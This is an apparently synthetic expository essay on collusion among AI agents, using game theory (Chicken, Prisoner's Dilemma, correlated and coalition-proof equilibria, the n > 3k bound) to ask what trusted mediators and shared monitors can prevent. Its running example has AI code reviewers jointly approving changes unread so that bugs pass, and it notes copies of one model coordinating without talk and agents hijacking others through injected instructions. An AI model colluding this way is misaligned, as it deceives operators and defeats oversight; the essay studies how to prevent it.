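# Collusion among AI agents: what mediators and shared monitors can prevent

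## Coalitions, mediators and monitors

AI agents collude when several of them jointly deviate from what their operator or the rules prescribe, in a way that serves an aim of their own. An agent here is an AI system, now usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The operator is the person or firm that sets the agents to work. Most of the theory comes from economists, whose subjects include cartels, and from computer scientists, who design networks that keep working when some of the machines don't follow the protocol.

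Definitions of collusion differ in what they require. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the word for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) also requires that the agents hide their coordination from the designer. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, give the usual definition, a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules that benefits the participants at the expense of others. The definition above does not require secrecy, because agents that openly agree to skip their work harm the operator as much as agents that do so covertly. It also does not require intent, which, as Hammond and colleagues point out, is hard to ascribe to something as basic as a trading algorithm. Nor does it require that the agents be rivals. Firms in a cartel profit by agreeing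 not to compete, but agents with one operator may have no reason to compete in the first place, because their interests may be compatible with each other and differ from the operator's.

### A committee that reviews code

Software firms have another person read each proposed change to a program before it goes into the product, and AI agents now do part of this reading. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that sends a team of agents to each change. The agents search for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. According to the product's help page, *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, each agent looks for a different class of problem. Anthropic introduced the system because many changes were being skimmed rather than read properly, and it reports that the share of its own changes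 with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. A human still decides whether to approve each change, but people come to rely on the agents' comments, and a busy engineer has little reason to look further if the agents make no comments on a long change.

Hammond and colleagues mention robustness as one reason to use several agents, because one may succeed where another fails. That works only if the agents do not fail together.

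Suppose three agents review every change, and half of the changes contain a bug. Careful reading always reveals whether there is one, and costs the agent 1 point of effort. The operator cannot check every verdict, so it pays an agent 4 points whenever that agent's verdict matches the majority of the three. (The numbers are fictitious, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that its reviewers earn points like this.)

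This is a game in the technical sense because it has players, actions each player can take, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how well each player does for every combination of actions. If all three agents read carefully, they always agree, and each gets 4 − 1 = 3. If one agent instead passes everything without reading, it matches the other two only on the changes without a bug, so its expected payoff falls to 2. A change of plan by one agent while the others carry on as before is called a unilateral deviation.

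*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy maximises that player's payoff given the others' strategies. No player can therefore gain by deviating alone. Careful reading by all three agents is a Nash equilibrium.

The arrangement in which all three agents read every change is a Nash equilibrium, but it fails if two agents deviate together. If two of them approve every change without reading it, they form the majority, so each receives 4 per change and the bugs go through. The third agent, still reading, matches them half the time and averages 2 − 1 = 1 after subtracting the effort of reading, so it would also do better to stop. Once all three have stopped, none of them gains by going back to reading alone. This outcome is therefore also a Nash equilibrium,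 and it holds without any promises or threats among the agents.

A coalition is a set of agents that deviate together. In this section, n is the number of agents and k is the size of the largest coalition that a guarantee covers. In the example, where n = 3, careful reading is safe for k = 1 but unsafe for k = 2. An operator who tests each reviewer separately and finds that none gains by slacking has shown only that careful reading is safe for k = 1.

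### Chicken, and a third party who recommends

The example also shows a problem with Nash equilibrium, since a game can have more than one. Aumann asks why any player should assume that the others will play their parts of a particular equilibrium. The usual answer is that each player does so because the others do, which he finds circular. A third party who makes recommendations gives the players a basis for predicting what the others will do, and can also lead them to outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces.

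The standard illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. Aumann uses these payoffs, with agent 1's payoff first:

| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

When one agent dares and the other yields, neither gains by switching alone, because the daring agent would drop from 7 to 6 and the yielding agent from 2 to 0. This gives two Nash equilibria, each favouring the agent that dares. In a third equilibrium, each agent yields with probability 2/3 and expects 14/3, or about 4.67. If both agents yield, each gets 6, but this is not an equilibrium because either could get 7 by daring instead.

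A mediator is a trusted party that takes private messages from the agents and sends each a private recommendation. In Chicken the agents have nothing to report, so the mediator only makes recommendations. It draws one of three outcomes, (yield, yield), (yield, dare) or (dare, yield), each with probability 1/3, and tells each agent only its own recommended action.

Each agent does best to obey if it expects the other to obey. An agent told to dare can infer that the other was told to yield, so obeying brings 7 and disobeying brings 6. For an agent told to yield, two of the three equally likely draws fit what it was told, so the other agent is equally likely to yield or dare. Obeying then brings ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 on average, while disobeying brings ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5.

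With the mediator, each agent averages (6 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 5 over the three draws, so the two together get 10. No lottery over the Nash equilibria could give both agents an average of 5, because together they get only 9 in either of the lopsided equilibria and about 9.33 in the randomised one.

A distribution over joint actions with this property, that no agent gains by disobeying its own private recommendation, is a correlated equilibrium. For two agents the condition takes one line. Write p(a, b) for the probability that the mediator recommends action a to agent 1 and b to agent 2, and u(a, b) for agent 1's payoff. Then for every action a that the mediator might recommend and every alternative a′,

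Σ p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over agent 2's actions b, and the same must hold with the roles reversed. For an agent that hears "yield" and considers daring, the sum is ⅓ × (6 − 7) + ⅓ × (2 − 0) = ⅓, which is positive, as required. The condition concerns an agent that disobeys alone; what the two could gain by disobeying together is a separate matter.

The mediator has to give each agent its recommendation privately. If it announced the whole draw, an agent that saw (yield, yield) would know that the other was about to yield, and would dare. The agents stay at (6, 6) a third of the time because an agent told to yield cannot tell whether the other was told the same.

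### Recommending, keeping information, punishing

Assigning tasks, hearing reports and punishing disobedience are separate jobs, and in the theory, a mediator does only some of them.

Recommending is the job in Chicken. The mediator there needs no information from anyone.

A mediator can also collect information and decide how much of it to pass on. Code reviewers, for instance, each know things about a change that the others do not. *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a review of the field since Aumann's 1974 paper, describes a mediator that asks each player for a report and then sends recommendations that depend on all the reports. Players now need a reason to report truthfully as well as to obey, because they are free to send false or empty messages, as *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form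 Games* (2022) stresses. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) points to the double deviation, in which a player lies to the mediator and then disobeys the resulting recommendation. A scheme can deter obedient agents from lying and honest agents from disobeying, yet fail to deter an agent from doing both.

A monitor is a system or person that watches the agents and reports or punishes deviations. It need not make recommendations, which are the mediator's job. A mediator can do that job without seeing what the agents do. Forges and Ray note that the mediators they describe do not directly observe the players' information or actions, so such a mediator would not know that an agent had disobeyed. Idowu and colleagues divide the monitor's work into monitoring (watching actions, messages and logs for warning signs), auditing (a closer examination afterwards) and sanctions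 (penalties meant to make collusion less rewarding than compliance).

The mediator in Chicken changes only what each agent knows, while a monitor that can punish agents changes their payoffs without recommending actions. In the three-reviewer example, a monitor could re-read one change in ten and fine any agent that passed a bug. Half the changes contain a bug, so an agent that passes everything is fined on one change in twenty on average. The two colluding reviewers each gained 1 point per change, so a fine of more than 20 points outweighs that gain.

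One piece of software can do all of this at once, and intermediaries in real markets often hold several of these powers. Dai and Merotto distinguish their mediator, which only exchanges information, from those in related models that also move money, set prices on the firms' behalf or punish over time. The distinction matters when reading the theorems, because a guarantee that assumes punishment may not hold for a system that can only advise.

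### What "trusted" and "shared" mean

A trusted mediator commits in advance to a rule for turning messages into recommendations, follows it, and reveals nothing the rule keeps private. It doesn't need good intentions or good judgment. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) allows the mediator to be any procedure or automated system that can commit in this way, including a smart contract, which is a program that executes fixed terms automatically.

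The agents also have to believe in the commitment. Suppose an agent in Chicken suspects that the mediator draws (yield, yield) more often than announced. If the agent is told to yield and is more than 2/3 sure that the other agent is yielding as well, it does better by daring, so it has no reason to follow the recommendation and the scheme fails.

An intermediary that the agents trust may be very effective at helping them collude. RealPage, a firm whose software recommends rents to landlords, based its recommendations on combined non-public data from competing landlords. Dai and Merotto cite it in connection with regulators' worry that intermediaries help competitors exchange sensitive information. The agents' trust is therefore not enough for an operator, who must also have chosen the mediator's rule or be willing to accept it.

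A mediator is shared when a single random draw determines every agent's recommendation. In Chicken, two separate mediators that each send "dare" to their own agent a third of the time would produce a collision in one round out of nine.

A trusted monitor reports what it observes and punishes according to the announced rule, without covering for agents that deviate or accusing agents that comply. This is a strong assumption if the monitor is itself an AI agent, because it could join the coalition. A shared monitor watches several agents and can compare their records. If a code reviewer misses a bug, a monitor that sees only that reviewer can conclude only that it seems careless. If two reviewers miss the same bugs week after week, a shared monitor can detect the pattern, which suggests that they may be colluding. A shared monitor may or may not run the same model as the agents it watches.

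### Cheap talk

Agents can also communicate directly through cheap talk, which means exchanging messages that don't bind them or directly affect their payoffs. In the game of Chicken, each agent can promise to yield, but an agent that believes the other's promise does better by not yielding.

*The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) compares two ways of adding communication to the same game. Before acting, players exchange messages for some rounds, either only with a mediator or privately with one another, which is called cheap talk. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, surveys work on when cheap talk can do everything a mediator can, which is the source of the bound n > 3k. This matters in practice because there may be no mediator that every agent and the operator trust.

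If an operator lets agents message each other directly so that they can coordinate honestly, they can also use the channel for any other purpose, including helping a coalition. Halpern argues that we should expect coalition members to communicate, and that a definition of stability is too weak if it lets them agree on a plan but then forbids further talk.

### Copies

Copies are agents that run the same model weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Copies may have different prompts, tools or histories. For example, an operator deploys three copies by starting one model three times and instructing one instance to look for security holes, another for logical errors and a third for slow code. A model family is a wider group whose members share weights or have closely related training, and may therefore act alike.

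The discussion of deviations has so far assumed that one agent, or k agents, change course while the rest do not. That assumption is doubtful for copies of the same model, since whatever in the weights leads one reviewer to approve a change without reading it may lead the others to do the same, even if they never communicate. Hammond and colleagues observe that the decisions of two AI systems can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and that systems derived from one base model may find it easier to reason about each other. They also describe how an agent might reason when it faces a close likeness of itself: the other will probably choose as I do, so I should choose what I would want us both to choose. This reasoning favours cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side is tempted to betray the other, but it also favours skipping the review when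 all the reviewers would rather not read the change.

Copies also make it harder to determine n, the number of agents. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can fork or restart an agent very easily, and ask at what point a slightly altered model counts as a new agent. Whether ten instances of one model count as ten agents in a theorem about coalitions depends on how independently they act.

An operator who relies on such a committee therefore needs answers to three questions. How can a trusted mediator or a shared monitor ensure that agents gain nothing by deviating together, as well as alone? For what numbers of agents, coalition sizes and forms of communication is this possible? Do the guarantees still hold when the agents are copies of one model, so that a coalition might form without any agent proposing it?

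## Theory of what a trusted mediator can prevent

In Chicken, the mediator makes it worthwhile for each agent to obey as long as the other obeys, but the two can still gain by disobeying together. Under the lottery over (yield, yield), (yield, dare) and (dare, yield), each agent averages 5. If they agree beforehand to ignore the mediator's recommendations and both yield, each gets 6. So a coalition can break a correlated equilibrium even when the mediator works perfectly.

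The agreement is itself fragile, because either agent could break it and get 7 by daring. Game theorists disagree on whether such an agreement should count against the mediator's scheme, and have proposed several definitions of an outcome that withstands coalitions.

### Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium

Aumann's 1959 definition of strong equilibrium is the strictest about fragile agreements because it counts them as possible deviations. A strategy profile is a strong equilibrium if no coalition of any size can deviate in a way that benefits every member. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, extend the idea to games with a mediator. They imagine that the mediator sends each agent a recommendation in a sealed envelope. The members of a coalition forward their envelopes, unopened, to a second mediator of their own, which reads the recommendations and sends the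 members new instructions. The agents outside the coalition open their envelopes and follow the recommendations.

In symbols, let μ(a) be the probability that the original mediator recommends the joint action a. Let S be the coalition, and let η(b_S | a_S) be the probability that the second mediator tells the members to play b_S after reading a_S. The agents then end up playing b with probability

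ν(b) = Σ μ(a_S, b_−S) × η(b_S | a_S),

where b_−S stands for the actions of the agents outside the coalition and the sum runs over all recommendations a_S that the members might have received. A strong correlated equilibrium is a μ for which no coalition can find an η that makes every member better off. If the coalition contains all the agents, nobody is left to obey the original mediator, and the agents can bring about any distribution they like. A scheme can therefore be strong only if no other outcome is better for all the agents at once, and the lottery in Chicken fails because (6, 6) is better for both.

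Moreno and Wooders consider this too demanding, because it lets a coalition overturn the mediator's scheme with an agreement that some of its own members would then break. They count only self-enforcing deviations. Any deviation by a single agent is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that makes everyone in that group better off. A correlated equilibrium is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that makes every member better off.

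This definition rules out the agreement that both agents yield, but the mediator's lottery in Chicken still fails. Moreno and Wooders point to another lottery, with probability 1/2 on (yield, yield) and 1/4 on each outcome where one agent yields and the other dares. It gives each agent ½ × 6 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 7 = 5.25. An agent told to yield now thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3, and expects 14/3 whether it obeys or dares, so it has no reason to disobey. An agent told to dare gets 7, the most the game offers. Neither agent can gain by deviating alone, so the new lottery is a correlated equilibrium. The agents cannot put any more weight on (yield, yield), because an agent told to yield would then prefer to dare.

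With two agents, a correlated equilibrium is coalition-proof exactly when no other correlated equilibrium is better for both agents. An operator who wants a coalition-proof scheme must therefore choose one of these equilibria. This restriction does no harm if the operator wants what the agents want, but otherwise it rules out many of the schemes the operator might prefer.

### Lying and disobeying together

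With three agents, a mediator can sometimes protect against coalitions when no Nash equilibrium can. In a game that Moreno and Wooders use, three agents each choose heads or tails. If all three match, agents 1 and 2 win 1 each and agent 3 loses 2. Otherwise, agents 1 and 2 lose 1 each and agent 3 wins 2. In every Nash equilibrium, agents 1 and 2 can do better by changing their choices together. A mediator can prevent this by flipping a coin and telling agents 1 and 2 to choose the same face, while agent 3 chooses at random. Each agent then averages zero. Agents 1 and 2 cannot improve on this together because they cannot predict agent 3's choice, and neither can gain by joining agent 3, whose interests are opposed to theirs.

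Now suppose the face of agent 1's coin is a fact known only to agent 1, which reports it to the mediator. The mediator tells agent 2 to match the report and agent 3 to choose the opposite face. If all agents comply, agents 1 and 2 always lose. If only agent 1 lies, agent 2 fails to match the true coin. If only agent 2 disobeys, agent 3 still has the wrong face. But if agent 1 lies and agent 2 disobeys, all three faces match and both win. This is the double deviation of the previous section, split between two agents, and a test that examines one agent at a time would miss it. The mediator can prevent it by telling agent 3 to choose at random, regardless of what agent 1 reports.

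### Before or after the recommendations arrive

So far, the coalition has made its plans before any agent saw its recommendation. Agents may also negotiate afterwards, when each knows its own recommendation. In Chicken, this later timing helps the mediator. An agent told to "dare" expects a payoff of 7 and will not join any agreement, so the original lottery remains stable if the agents can negotiate only at that stage.

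Bloch and Dutta (2006), in *Correlated Equilibria, Incomplete Information and Coalitional Deviations*, show that some lotteries are vulnerable to collusion only before the draw and others only after it. Suppose a lottery gives two agents (0, 3) or (3, 0) with equal probability, and they could have (2, 2) instead. Before the draw, each expects 1.5, so both prefer to switch. After it, the agent due to receive 3 refuses. Now suppose a lottery usually gives both agents 4 but occasionally 1, and another equilibrium gives both 2. Neither agent would give up the lottery in advance, but if they learn that they will each receive 1, both gain by switching.

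Agents that negotiate after the draw have to believe what the others say they heard, so Bloch and Dutta let a coalition use only credible claims. A claim is credible if an agent with a different recommendation would rather keep to the mediator's scheme than make that claim falsely. In the second example, an agent that knows it is about to get 4 has no reason to pretend that the draw was bad, since it would end up with 2. A two-agent game always has at least one equilibrium that is coalition-proof before the recommendations arrive. Even with the restriction to credible claims, Bloch and Dutta find a two-agent game in which no equilibrium is coalition-proof after they arrive.

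An operator can partly control when agents are able to message each other. If they can do so only before the mediator sends its recommendations, or only afterwards, the operator needs to check just one kind of deviation. Agents that can message each other at any time can use both kinds.

### Limits on size, and talk inside the coalition

The definitions above allow coalitions of any size. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) studies when agents can do without the mediator. It considers only coalitions of at most k agents, on the grounds that a large coalition is hard to coordinate. A strategy profile is k-resilient if no coalition of at most k agents can deviate so that all its members gain. It is strongly k-resilient if no such coalition can deviate so that even one member gains. For k = 1, both are the same as Nash equilibrium.

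The game of Chicken shows how resilience and strong resilience differ for k = 2. In the Nash equilibrium where agent 1 dares and agent 2 yields, their payoffs are 7 and 2. No joint deviation benefits both, because agent 1 already has the most it can get, so the equilibrium is 2-resilient. If both yield instead, agent 2's payoff rises from 2 to 6 while agent 1's falls from 7 to 6, so the equilibrium is not strongly 2-resilient.

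Abraham and colleagues give several possible reasons why agent 1 would go along with that. One member may have hijacked the others, as can happen with machines on a network, or may threaten them, or may gain so much that it can pay them for their help. All three reasons matter for AI agents. For example, an agent that can insert instructions into another's input may not need to offer it anything.

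Both definitions also let the members of a coalition exchange private messages while they carry out the deviation. Abraham and colleagues explain why with a game for four agents. Agents 1 and 2 each have a private bit, 0 or 1, and all combinations are equally likely. Every agent can choose PASS or PUNISH, and agents 3 and 4 can also guess agent 1's bit. If anyone plays PUNISH, everyone gets −1. Otherwise the payoffs are as follows:

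| | Passes | Guesses correctly | Guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 3 or 4 receives** | 1 | 5 | −5 |

Agents 1 and 2 receive whatever agent 3 receives if agent 2's bit is 0, and whatever agent 4 receives if it is 1.

If everyone passes, everyone gets 1. Suppose the agents cannot talk, and they judge their plans before they learn their bits. Then no plan benefits all three of agents 1, 2 and 3. If agent 3 guesses blindly, it is right half the time and averages ½ × 5 + ½ × (−5) = 0, which is worse than passing. If the three agree on the guess in advance, agent 1 can play PUNISH whenever the guess is wrong. That raises agent 3's average to 2, but agents 1 and 2 then average 1, the same as when everyone passes.

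If agents 1, 2 and 3 can talk, agent 1 can tell agent 3 its bit, and agent 3 then guesses it correctly and gets 5. Agent 4, outside the coalition, still passes and gets 1. Agents 1 and 2 therefore get 5 when agent 2's bit is 0 and get 1 otherwise, an average of 3. (The paper prints 2.5, but its payoffs give 3, and either figure is more than 1.) All three members gain, so a single private message gives them a reason to deviate. Abraham and colleagues also describe a variant with different payoffs, in which agent 2 first tells agent 1 its bit, and agent 1 then tells agent 3 its own bit only when the guess would help all three.

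If an operator tests its agents without a private channel and sees no joint deviation, it cannot conclude that the same agents won't deviate together once they can communicate privately. More communication usually helps agents reach good outcomes, but here it also gives a coalition the information it needed to deviate.

### When nothing is stable

A strong equilibrium may not exist at all, with or without a mediator. The Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to prove this. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, use these payoffs:

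| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Suppose a mediator sometimes tells agent 1 to cooperate. By defecting instead, agent 1 gets 1 rather than 0.6 if agent 2 cooperates, and 0.2 rather than 0 if agent 2 defects. Agent 1 therefore disobeys, and the same holds for agent 2. Since neither agent will follow a recommendation to cooperate, the mediator can only recommend (defect, defect). But the two agents can then switch together to (cooperate, cooperate), which raises each agent's payoff from 0.2 to 0.6. The game has no strong correlated equilibrium because, whatever the mediator recommends, either one agent alone or both together can gain by deviating.

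(Defect, defect) is still coalition-proof, because an agreement to cooperate isn't self-enforcing. How much this helps the operator depends on what it wants. If the agents are sellers that the rules require to compete, "cooperate" means keeping prices high, and the operator or regulator is relying on each seller's incentive to undercut the others to break up the cartel. If the operator wants the agents to cooperate, its problem is that each agent can gain by defecting alone.

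With three agents, a game may not have even a coalition-proof equilibrium. In an example that Moreno and Wooders take from Einy and Peleg, any two agents can shut out the third and divide 5 points between them, 3 for one and 2 for the other. Agent 1 gets the 3 in a pair with agent 2, agent 2 gets it in a pair with agent 3, and agent 3 gets it in a pair with agent 1. No outcome gives the agents more than 5 points in total, so whatever the mediator recommends, at least one agent averages 5/3 or less. That agent gains by taking the 2 in a pair with the agent that would then get 3. The partner also gains, since it averages at most 2.6 in any correlated equilibrium where the first agent has the lowest payoff. Neither then gains by leaving the pair, so the deviation is self-enforcing and the mediator's recommendation is not coalition-proof.

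### Making the gain from deviation as small as possible

Liu and colleagues respond to these failures by dropping the requirement that no coalition should gain. They look for the scheme under which the most tempting deviation is least tempting. The minimum average-strong equilibrium (MASE) is the distribution π over joint actions that minimises

max over S, max over â_S of (1/|S|) × Σ E[u_i(â_S, a_−S) − u_i(a)].

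The sum is over the members i of the coalition S, and |S| is the number of members. The joint action a is drawn from π, â_S is what the coalition plays instead, and u_i is agent i's payoff. The bracketed expression is agent i's gain when the coalition switches to â_S and everyone else obeys. The two maxima select the coalition and the deviation with the largest average gain, which is called the coalition exploitability of π. Averaging makes sense if members can compensate each other, so that a coalition acts whenever its total gain is positive. Some π always minimizes this quantity, even in games with no strong equilibrium.

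In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the solution has one agent defect while the other cooperates, with either assignment equally likely. Each agent's expected payoff is 0.5. An agent that always defects changes the outcome only in the half of cases where it was meant to cooperate. It gains 0.2 in those cases, or 0.1 on average. If both agents cooperate instead, each gets 0.6, which is also a gain of 0.1. No other deviation does better, so the value is 0.1.

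| Scheme | Largest gain alone | Largest average gain as a pair | Coalition exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Half on each asymmetric outcome | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No scheme can go below 0.1. Let p be the weight on (cooperate, cooperate), q the total weight on the two asymmetric outcomes, and r the weight on (defect, defect). An agent that always defects gains 0.4p + 0.1q, averaged over the two agents. A pair that always cooperates gains 0.1q + 0.4r per member. Because p + q + r = 1, the mean of these two gains is 0.2 − 0.1q, which is at least 0.1, so at least one of the gains is also at least 0.1. A scheme can reach this bound only if q = 1 and the two asymmetric outcomes have equal weight. If their weights differ, the agent that cooperates more often gains more than 0.1 by defecting.

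The agents still have a reason to disobey, so the mediator needs something else to penalize disobedience. The half-and-half scheme reduces the penalty required. Suppose a monitor catches every disobedient act and fines the agent responsible. With the scheme, a fine just above 0.2 per act deters both a lone agent and a pair. Holding the agents to (cooperate, cooperate) or (defect, defect) would require a fine above 0.4.

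In the formula, the coalition chooses its actions before hearing any recommendation. An agent that waits for its recommendation can sometimes gain more. In this game, an agent told to cooperate knows that the other is about to defect, so it gains 0.2 for certain by defecting too. Its average gain is still 0.1, but in other games an agent that waits could gain more than the coalition exploitability.

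### How hard it is to find the best scheme

A small game like this can be solved by hand. For larger ones, Liu and colleagues show that computing a MASE even approximately is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time stays manageable as the number of agents grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This holds even if only single agents can deviate. Finding some scheme in which no single agent gains by deviating is easy compared with finding the scheme that makes this gain as small as possible.

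A game's difficulty depends on which agents affect one another. Liu and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each agent and a line between two agents if both influence the same agent's payoff. Treewidth measures how far this graph is from a tree, a graph without loops. To compute it, one divides the agents into overlapping groups that connect like the branches of a tree, so that every linked pair shares at least one group. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, using the division that makes the largest group as small as possible.

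If agents work in a line and each agent's pay depends only on its own work and that of the agent before it, the treewidth is 1. In a committee that pays its members for matching the majority, every agent affects every other, and the treewidth is n − 1. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as A^(treewidth + 1), where A is the number of actions per agent. With 20 agents and two actions each, there are 4 combinations of actions per group for the line and about a million for the committee. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth.

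The algorithm pits a correlator, which proposes joint actions, against a deviator, which picks a coalition and a deviation. In each round, both choose the best response to everything the other has done so far, with random noise added. The average of the correlator's choices approaches the best scheme. The running time rises with the number of coalitions considered, which is a reason to limit their size. Twenty agents can form more than a million coalitions, but only 210 with at most two members.

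A strong equilibrium fails only if every member of a coalition gains, so a natural objective is to minimise the gain of the member that benefits least. This is even harder than minimising the average gain. Liu and colleagues prove that approximating it is NP-hard even when the treewidth is two and the number of joint actions is modest, which is one reason they work with averages.

They also ran simulations in which standard learning algorithms played games with randomly drawn payoffs. The algorithms settled on outcomes with much larger coalition gains than the MASE. In a second set of games, these gains grew with the size of the game, even when only single agents and pairs could deviate. But the best scheme from which no single agent gains by committing to a deviation in advance came close to the MASE. In games of this kind, an operator may be able to keep protection against lone deviators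 and still get most of the protection against coalitions, if it chooses the scheme deliberately.

### A mediator that acts for the agents

In Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006), the mediator can also act on behalf of agents that give it permission, and it does so by a rule announced in advance. It cannot force anyone to delegate, and an agent that declines plays the game directly.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for the delegating agent if only one does. Each agent can then cooperate, defect or delegate.

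| | Agent 2 delegates | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 delegates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If both agents delegate, each gets 0.6. If only one withdraws, the mediator defects on behalf of the other, so the agent that withdrew gets 0.2 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The agents cannot both get more than 0.6 by withdrawing together, because no outcome of the original game allows it. Cooperation is therefore a strong equilibrium, which a mediator that only makes recommendations could not achieve. Coalition exploitability is 0, compared with 0.1 under the best scheme of recommendations.

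The difference arises because the mediator takes an agent's refusal to delegate into account when it acts, whereas an agent that disobeys a recommendation faces an opponent that has already committed to its action.

Both agents defecting without delegating is still an equilibrium, because neither gains by delegating alone, although an agent never loses by delegating instead of defecting. The cooperative outcome is also not strongly 2-resilient. If agent 1 controls agent 2, it can withdraw both from the mediator, defect itself and have agent 2 cooperate, which gives agent 1 a payoff of 1. Side payments alone would not make this deviation worthwhile, since the two agents' combined payoff would fall from 1.2 to 1.

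Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that mediators of this kind can make desirable behaviour stable against coalitions in a broad class of settings. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare mediators with different amounts of information about the agents' actions, and find a natural class that can support fair and efficient outcomes against coalitions. In both cases, the agents have to trust the mediator to make the decisions they delegate, not just to advise them.

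### Changing the game itself

A designer who can do more than mediate can also give conspirators a reason to turn on each other. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions*, describe three pirates with 300 coins. If exactly two defect, they take 150 each and leave the third with nothing; otherwise all three get 100. The designer adds a third option, to betray. If one of the two conspirators betrays while the other defects, the betrayer gets all 300 coins. If both betray, the third pirate gets all 300. Two pirates would still gain by defecting together, but each would then gain more by betraying the other, so their agreement is unstable.

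Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can add actions of this kind to any game with bounded payoffs and protect any chosen Nash equilibrium against coalitions of any size. This is the weaker kind of protection, because it covers only deviations that some member would want to abandon. It would not cover deviations by members that act as one, as copies of the same model might, because they would have no incentive to betray each other.

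Penalties are a more direct remedy. In *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026), players sign a contract under which anyone who defects forfeits part of its payoff, which the other players do not receive. In the dilemma above, a penalty of 0.5 reduces the payoff from defecting against a cooperator to 0.5, below the 0.6 from cooperating. Against a defector, defecting now yields −0.3, while cooperating yields 0. Each agent therefore cooperates whatever the other does, and neither incurs the penalty. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, each player does best to sign.

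Fligler requires the cooperative outcome to give the players at least as large a total payoff as any other outcome. Otherwise the players could sign a different contract, move to an outcome with a larger total and share the difference.

### Deviations that all the agents prefer

The committee of code reviewers does not meet that condition. Its three agents get 3 points each when they all read and 4 each when none does. If they all follow a mediator's recommendation to read carefully, they therefore get less than they can without the mediator.

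The weaker definitions of stability don't help the operator here. The agreement to stop reading is self-enforcing because it earns each reviewer 4 points, the maximum, so none can gain by breaking it. The agents can plan before or after the mediator makes its recommendation, since a recommendation to read contains no information that would divide them. They can also refuse to delegate. Even if one honest reviewer delegates, the mediator controls only one of three votes, and the two that skip the reading still form the majority and earn 4 points each.

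Minimising the gain from deviation would make the outcome worse. When nobody reads, no coalition can gain by deviating, so the coalition exploitability is 0, the lowest possible value in any game where agents can choose not to deviate. An operator who asked for the most stable scheme without specifying which outcomes were acceptable would therefore get a committee that approves every bug.

To make careful reading stable, the operator has to change what the agents earn. It could fine reviewers that approve changes with bugs, or reward a reviewer for reporting another that has stopped reading. Both require someone who can check whether a reviewer read the change, which a mediator that only receives messages and sends recommendations cannot do.

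## Theory of replacing the mediator with a protocol, and the n > 3k bound

Sometimes there is no mediator that every agent trusts. Agents from rival firms, for example, may not accept a mediator that one of the firms runs. They could instead do the mediator's work themselves by following a protocol, a fixed set of rules about who sends which messages to whom. If there are n agents and n > 3k, a protocol can replace any mediator and keep its protection against coalitions of up to k agents.

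The bound applies to replacing a mediator with a protocol, not to using a mediator that exists and that the agents trust. The mediator in Chicken works with two agents, although 2 is less than 3 × 1. Having more than 3k agents also doesn't stop k of them from colluding. Suppose the committee of code reviewers has ten members, with the same payoffs as before. Two of them agree that each will read half of the changes and tell the other its verdict. Both still match the majority every time, and each now gets 4 − ½ = 3.5 instead of 3. Ten is more than 3 × 2, but careful reading by everyone was never 2-resilient, so a protocol has no protection against pairs to preserve.

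### Reproducing what the mediator does

Abraham and colleagues define what it means for cheap talk to replace a mediator. A protocol implements the mediator's scheme if, whatever private information the agents hold, it produces every joint action with the same probability as the scheme. Following the protocol must also be an equilibrium that withstands the same coalitions, so agents have no reason to cheat during the talk or ignore its result.

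Chicken shows why this is harder than drawing lots. The mediator there tells each agent only its own part of the outcome, whereas two agents that talk directly both know every message between them. Once they finish talking, neither learns anything more about what the other will do, so they will stick to a plan only if it is a Nash equilibrium. They can toss a coin to decide who dares, but they cannot match the average of 5 each that they get with the mediator.

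If two more agents with no stake in the outcome join the talk, n = 4 and the bound holds for k = 1. The four can then draw one of the three outcomes without any single agent learning more than its own recommendation. A driver that teams up with one of the newcomers may be able to learn what the other driver will do, because the guarantee does not cover coalitions of two.

### Agents with unknown aims

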